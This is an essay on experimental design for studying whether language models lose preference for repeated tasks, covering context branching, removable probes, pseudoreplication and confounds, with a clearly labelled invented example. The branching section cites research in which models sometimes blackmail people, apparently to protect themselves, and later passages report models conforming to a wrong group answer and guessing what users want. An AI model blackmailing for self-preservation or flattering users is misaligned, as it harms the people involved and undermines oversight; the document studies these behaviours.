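An animal researcher can test a rat only once in any particular state, because the test changes the rat and the researcher can't undo the change. For example, a pellet earned during the test makes the rat slightly less hungry. Bernal-Gamboa and colleagues therefore needed a separate group of mealworm pupae for each test of recovery.

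A language model's context is text, so an experimenter can copy it, continue it many times, or edit it and run it again. This makes some comparisons much cleaner than they could be with animals, but it does not replace tests that need memory between sessions.

### Branching from a saved context

Branching means saving the text so far and sending it to the model many times, each time with a different new message at the end.

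Each branch needs many runs, because software usually draws tokens partly at random. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) cut off a model's written reasoning at a given sentence and had the model continue from there 100 times. In scenarios where models sometimes blackmail someone, apparently to protect themselves, they found that sentences about self-preservation had little effect on whether the model went on to blackmail. A model that writes "I could use a break from puzzles" may likewise have picked a summary task for some other reason, so an experimenter should count the model's choices and give little weight to its explanations.

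Two branches of a conversation can differ by a single message. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) took mental-health conversations with a worrying reply, changed only the user message just before that reply, and compared the two versions of each conversation.

An experimenter can also change the conversation history. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) took finished conversations in which a user had revealed a task bit by bit. They replaced the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. Scores rose slightly, by an average of 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. Because the edit also shortened the conversations, they repeated "Acknowledged" in a smaller set until each reply had its original length. The gain was almost the same, at 0.068 compared with 0.069 for the short version.

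They then replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 63.7 per cent of these, at least one replacement improved the final answer, though most replacements made no difference. The same method could show whether a fall in preference comes from all the rounds of a task or from one round that went wrong.

### Questions that leave no trace

If an experimenter asks a model to choose after every round of work, the context fills up with earlier choices. The model might then repeat itself, or alternate for the sake of variety. A removable probe avoids this. The experimenter copies the context, offers the choice to the copy, records the answer and discards the copy. The original context continues without the question. (Any memory feature has to be off, or the software might save a note about it.)

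Ensign and colleagues used a temporary message of this kind to ask models whether they wanted to leave a conversation. This method also lets the experimenter read the answer directly from the token probabilities, at least if the model answers without reasoning first. However, Ensign and colleagues estimated the false alarm rate at 22 per cent. Removing a question stops it from affecting later rounds, but its wording still affects the answer.

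Experimenters can also ask separate copies of a model different questions. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) had models decide how much of $10 to send to another player, who might return some of it. In a separate call, they asked how much the model expected back if it sent everything. Two versions of a model, trained on different descriptions of AI users, saw the same record of fair play by an AI user. They expected similar returns, $14.90 and $15.20, but one sent about $8.60 and the other $3.70. A model's ratings of how much it wants a puzzle are therefore a poor substitute for its choices.

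The model should also have to do the task it picks, as in Wang and colleagues' study of task preferences. They cut off long professional tasks after 300 tokens, which the models could not know in advance. An experimenter can do the same on a copy that is about to be discarded.

### A worked experiment

The results in this example experiment are invented. A model can either solve a number puzzle or summarise a short article, and in fresh contexts it picks the puzzle 80 per cent of the time. The experimenter prepares three kinds of context, all with the same number of tokens and turns, and offers the choice at the end of each.

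| What comes before the choice | Puzzle chosen (invented) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% |
| 20 rounds of puzzles | 55% |
| 20 rounds of summaries | 80% |
| 20 rounds of neutral text | 78% |

The rate falls by 25 points after puzzles and by 2 after neutral text, so 23 points of the fall are not due to length.

The result after summaries is harder to interpret, because a summary is one of the two options. If twenty summaries make both tasks less appealing to the model, the effects could cancel out and leave the rate at 80 per cent. Another set of contexts with twenty rounds of translation would show whether work in general lowers the rate.

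Removable probes can also show when the rate falls. If it is 74 per cent after five rounds, 66 after ten and 59 after fifteen, the decline is gradual. If it stays at 80 until round 14 and then drops to 55, the experimenter should read round 14, because the model may have failed a puzzle there.

### Why the context is the unit

Suppose the experimenter prepares 40 contexts of each kind, with different puzzles, articles or passages in each, and runs the choice in 25 copies of each context. That gives 1,000 choices for each row of the table, but they are not independent, because if one set of puzzles is unusually dull, all 25 copies share it. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns against analysing individual responses as if they came from independent participants, an error called pseudoreplication.

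The effective number of observations is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where n is the total number of choices, m is the number of copies per context, and ρ measures how alike the choices from one context are, from 0 (no more alike than any others) to 1 (identical). With ρ = 0.2, the 1,000 choices are worth 1,000/5.8, or about 172.

Wrongly treating all the choices as independent gives a 95 per cent interval of about 19 to 27 for the 23-point difference. The correct interval is about 13 to 33, which is still clearly above zero. For the 2-point difference between fresh contexts and neutral text, the correct interval is about −7 to 11, so this experiment could not show whether length had any effect.

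Increasing the number of copies of each context from 25 to 1,000 would narrow the intervals by only about 7 per cent. Using 80 contexts with 12 copies each would narrow them by about 24 per cent, with slightly fewer choices than the original design.

The simplest correct analysis is to calculate one percentage per context and treat those 40 percentages as the data. When Li and colleagues replaced single replies, they similarly averaged their 1,440 usable results within each of 237 conversations before averaging across conversations. Even with 40 good contexts, the conclusion applies only to the one model tested.

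### Does the preference come back?

The recovery tests all branch from the 40 contexts that contain puzzles, where the rate is 55 per cent, so the experimenter can compare each context with itself. If a timestamp raises the rate from 30 to 42 per cent in one context and from 75 to 87 per cent in another, the effect is 12 percentage points in both.

In the first test, the experimenter waits overnight and then offers the choice without adding anything to the context. A transformer's rate should still be about 55 per cent, so this test checks the equipment. If the rate changes, the software may be adding a date, or the company may have replaced the model.

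In the second branch, the experimenter adds "It is now the next day." Any rise in the rate is elicited recovery. Another branch should get the message "It is now one minute later", because any added message could raise the rate by interrupting the sequence of puzzles.

In the third, 20 rounds of neutral text follow the puzzles. A rise here could come from dilution, so the experimenter also needs contexts with the same neutral text before the puzzles.

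In the fourth, the experimenter deletes rounds. Deleting all of them produces a fresh context, so the rate returns to 80 per cent whatever caused the fall. Deleting only some is more informative. One copy could keep only rounds 1 to 5 and another only rounds 16 to 20. Both then contain five puzzles, and if the experimenter assigned the puzzles to rounds at random, the main difference is how the model wrote its solutions early and late in the session. If the late rounds lower the rate more, something in the model's later writing contributes to the fall. Perhaps its solutions had become curt, and the model is continuing in that style.

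### A new kind of puzzle, and an interruption

To test stimulus specificity, the experimenter replaces the number puzzle with a word puzzle and keeps a summary as the alternative. The model may choose word puzzles at a different rate to begin with, so this choice needs its own baseline. If the model picks the word puzzle 76 per cent of the time in fresh contexts and 74 per cent after twenty number puzzles, the weakening is largely specific to number puzzles. As with the rats' grain and sugar pellets, the experimenter should also run the reverse test, giving the model repeated word puzzles and then offering a number puzzle.

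To test dishabituation, the experimenter inserts one unrelated and surprising request, such as converting a recipe for four people to one for thirty, and then offers the original choice again. The request should be short, so that the added text itself weakens the effect of the earlier rounds as little as possible. A control run uses a dull message of the same length. If both messages equally raise the rate at which the model picks the repeated option, the surprise made no difference.

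### Controls, and the mistakes they prevent

Pasting in puzzle solutions that a person or another model wrote could save money, but it can exaggerate or hide an effect. Ensign and colleagues found that reading another model's replies could make models up to four times as likely to leave a conversation, for reasons they could not fully explain. When Macar and colleagues inserted handwritten sentences or sentences from other models to discourage blackmail, the effects were small and unstable. Sentences with the same meaning that the model had produced itself at that point had much larger effects. The main contexts should therefore contain the model's own solutions.

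A history written by someone else is still useful as a control. A transformer keeps no record of who produced a token, so pasted text that exactly matches the model's own will produce the same choice rate. But the experimenter can present the same twenty solutions as a document about another solver's work. If the rate still falls to 55 per cent, reading about puzzles is enough to cause the fall, and it would be a mistake to attribute it to the model's own work.

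The experimenter should tell another copy of the model "You have just solved twenty puzzles" without giving it any puzzles, so as not to mistake the model's repetition of a familiar story about boredom for an effect of the puzzles.

The prompts should also hide the experiment's purpose. In Solomon Asch's studies of conformity, people often agreed with a group that gave an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, ran a version of these studies on language models. The open model gpt-oss-120B never followed the group when the prompt presented the task as routine, but did so 83.3 per cent of the time when the prompt named the Asch experiment. It sometimes stated the right answer and then overrode it. When invented symbols replaced the lines, it followed the group 39.2 per cent of the time if the prompt named the experiment. Two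 Llama models hardly changed in either version.

A prompt that mentions satiation could similarly lead a model to produce the textbook result. An experimenter can test for this by also running a version that states the experiment's purpose. If the fall is much larger in that version, the model can act out the result when told the purpose. If it is not much larger, the model may still be acting in both versions, because it might recognise the experiment without being told.

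The order of the options matters too. Suppose the model picks the puzzle 95 per cent of the time when it is listed first and 65 per cent when it is listed second. The average across both orders is 80 per cent, but an experimenter who always lists the puzzle first would start from 95 and could see a rise of at most 5 points. The order bias may also change as the context grows, so each order should appear equally often in every arm.

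Finally, the model may be guessing what the user wants. Someone who has asked for twenty puzzles and now offers a summary as an alternative may seem to want a change. To test this, the experimenter can add that the user has no preference between the tasks. If the rate returns to 80 per cent, the model was probably trying to please the user.

### Does performance fall as the context grows?

Language models often perform worse in long contexts, which is the nearest thing they have to fatigue. In *Context Rot*, a 2025 report from the company Chroma, Hong, Troynikov and Huber varied the length of the input while keeping simple tasks equally hard. All 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and models from the Claude 4 family, became less reliable as the input grew. One task only involved copying out a series of repeated words. The order of the surrounding sentences also affected the results, so a coherent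 essay and a shuffled version of it are not interchangeable as neutral text.

Researchers disagree about whether context length itself harms performance. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) argue that it does in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They padded questions from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, to 30,000 tokens. Llama-3.1-8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 questions word for word, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2 per cent. Performance also fell when the filler was blank space, although unevenly. With 30,000 blank tokens, accuracy on MMLU fell by 1 percentage point for GPT-4o and by 67.6 points for Claude 3.5.

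Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, found that ordinary filler barely reduced a small Qwen model's accuracy when it only had to find a fact, such as "The secret code of the river is 4821." The model answered correctly at least 96 per cent of the time when the fact was surrounded by up to 32,000 tokens of random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence. Accuracy fell to between 11 and 21 per cent when the filler consisted of similar sentences, some of which gave the river a different code.

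The two findings are partly compatible, because finding a fact is easier than reasoning about it. Liu also confirmed that blank space lowers accuracy. On MMLU, 4,096 tokens of blank space reduced the same model's accuracy from 59.1 to 36.0 per cent, while visible neutral text reduced it only to 57.5. An experimenter should therefore use real text as filler. But neutral text may not control adequately for twenty rounds of puzzles, which resemble each other and may compete for attention as Liu's sentences did. The rounds of summaries or translation match the puzzles better in this respect.

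The text must also be neutral about the choice. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models the same questions before and after various activities. After reading political books and other publications, Grok 4 changed 27.2 per cent of its stated political positions and 23.3 per cent of its choices during tasks. According to AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), the changes followed the politics of the text. An article on the joys of mathematics could similarly shift a preference for puzzles without any satiation.

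The number of steps may matter more than the number of tokens. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine models, most of them now old, on tasks with up to 32 dependent steps. In long tasks, average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last third. As steps were added, success fell faster when the models were given a shortened history, and at about the same rate when they were given all the steps in one message. The shortened history also removed some of the models' own earlier reasoning, so this result does not show that a shorter context is itself harmful. Still, the study is a good reason to match conditions on the number of rounds as well as the number of tokens.

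The shrinking responses in *Humanize MLE Agents* look even more like fatigue. Average response length fell by 30 to 45 per cent between the first two hours of a session and hours three to five. When two agents took turns on the same project, each starting with a cleared context, response length stayed at 86.4 per cent of its early level, compared with 60.7 per cent for agents working alone. This suggests that the accumulated context, and not only the changing needs of the project, shortens responses, although the change of agent could also have helped to keep them long.

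In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026), four large open models searched for answers to difficult questions. They often gave up, or gave an uncertain wrong answer, long before their context windows were full. Among searches of similar length, those with more failed attempts generally ended this way more often, and telling the models to keep going had limited effect. Repeated failure is evidence that the answer will be hard to find, so giving up after it doesn't necessarily show lost motivation.

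The main danger in the worked experiment is that a struggling model chooses more or less at random. Its rate of choosing puzzles would then drift from 80 per cent towards 50, which could explain the invented result of 55 per cent. The experimenter should therefore test an unrelated preference in the same contexts, such as poems over data entry. If the model picks the poem 85 per cent of the time in fresh contexts but 60 per cent after twenty puzzles, its choices in general have become less consistent. Random choice is a weaker explanation if the rate for puzzles falls well below 50 per cent.

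### What each explanation predicts

The table compares six explanations. Here, a drive is a state that puzzles satisfy, that carries forward through the context, and that builds up again over text without puzzles. "Usual" means the rate in fresh contexts, "low" and "high" mean below and above it, and "returns" means that a low or high rate moves back towards usual. The last column marks explanations that the arm's results cannot distinguish.

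| Arm | Drive | Habituation | Priming | Guess about the user | Imitated boredom | Decline with length | Cannot be told apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 rounds of puzzles | Low | Low | High | Low or high | Low | Low | Drive, habituation, boredom, length |
| 20 rounds of summaries | Usual or high | High | Low | Low or high | High | Low | Drive, habituation, boredom; priming, length |
| 20 rounds of neutral text | Usual or high | Usual | Usual | Usual | Usual | Low | All except length |
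| Puzzles only described | Usual | Usual | Slightly high | Low or high | Low | Usual | Drive, habituation, length; guess, boredom |
| Puzzles, then an unrecorded pause | Low | Low | High | Low or high | Low | Low | Same as without the pause |
| Puzzles, then "next day" | Low | Low | High | Returns | Returns | Low | Drive, habituation, length; guess, boredom |
| Puzzles, then neutral text | Returns | Returns | Returns | Returns | Returns | Low | All except length |
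| Puzzles, then deletion | Usual | Usual | Usual | Usual | Usual | Usual | All |
| Puzzles, then a new kind of puzzle | Low | Returns | Usual or high | Low or high | Returns | Low | Drive, length; habituation, boredom |
| Puzzles, then an interruption | Low | Returns | High | Unclear | Returns | Low | Drive, length; habituation, boredom |
| Puzzles, then "the user has no preference" | Low | Low | High | Usual | Low | Low | Drive, habituation, boredom, length |

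The invented results count against priming, which predicts a rise after puzzles, and against length as the main cause. They are also weaker evidence for boredom than they first seem. Someone bored by twenty summaries should be keener than usual on a puzzle, but the rate after summaries was the usual 80 per cent.

The predicted results for drive and habituation differ in only two arms, the one with a new kind of puzzle and the one with an interruption. The drive prediction for the new puzzle assumes that any puzzle would satisfy the drive. If the drive were for number puzzles alone, the result in that arm would be the same as for habituation to number puzzles, and only the interruption arm could distinguish drive from habituation.
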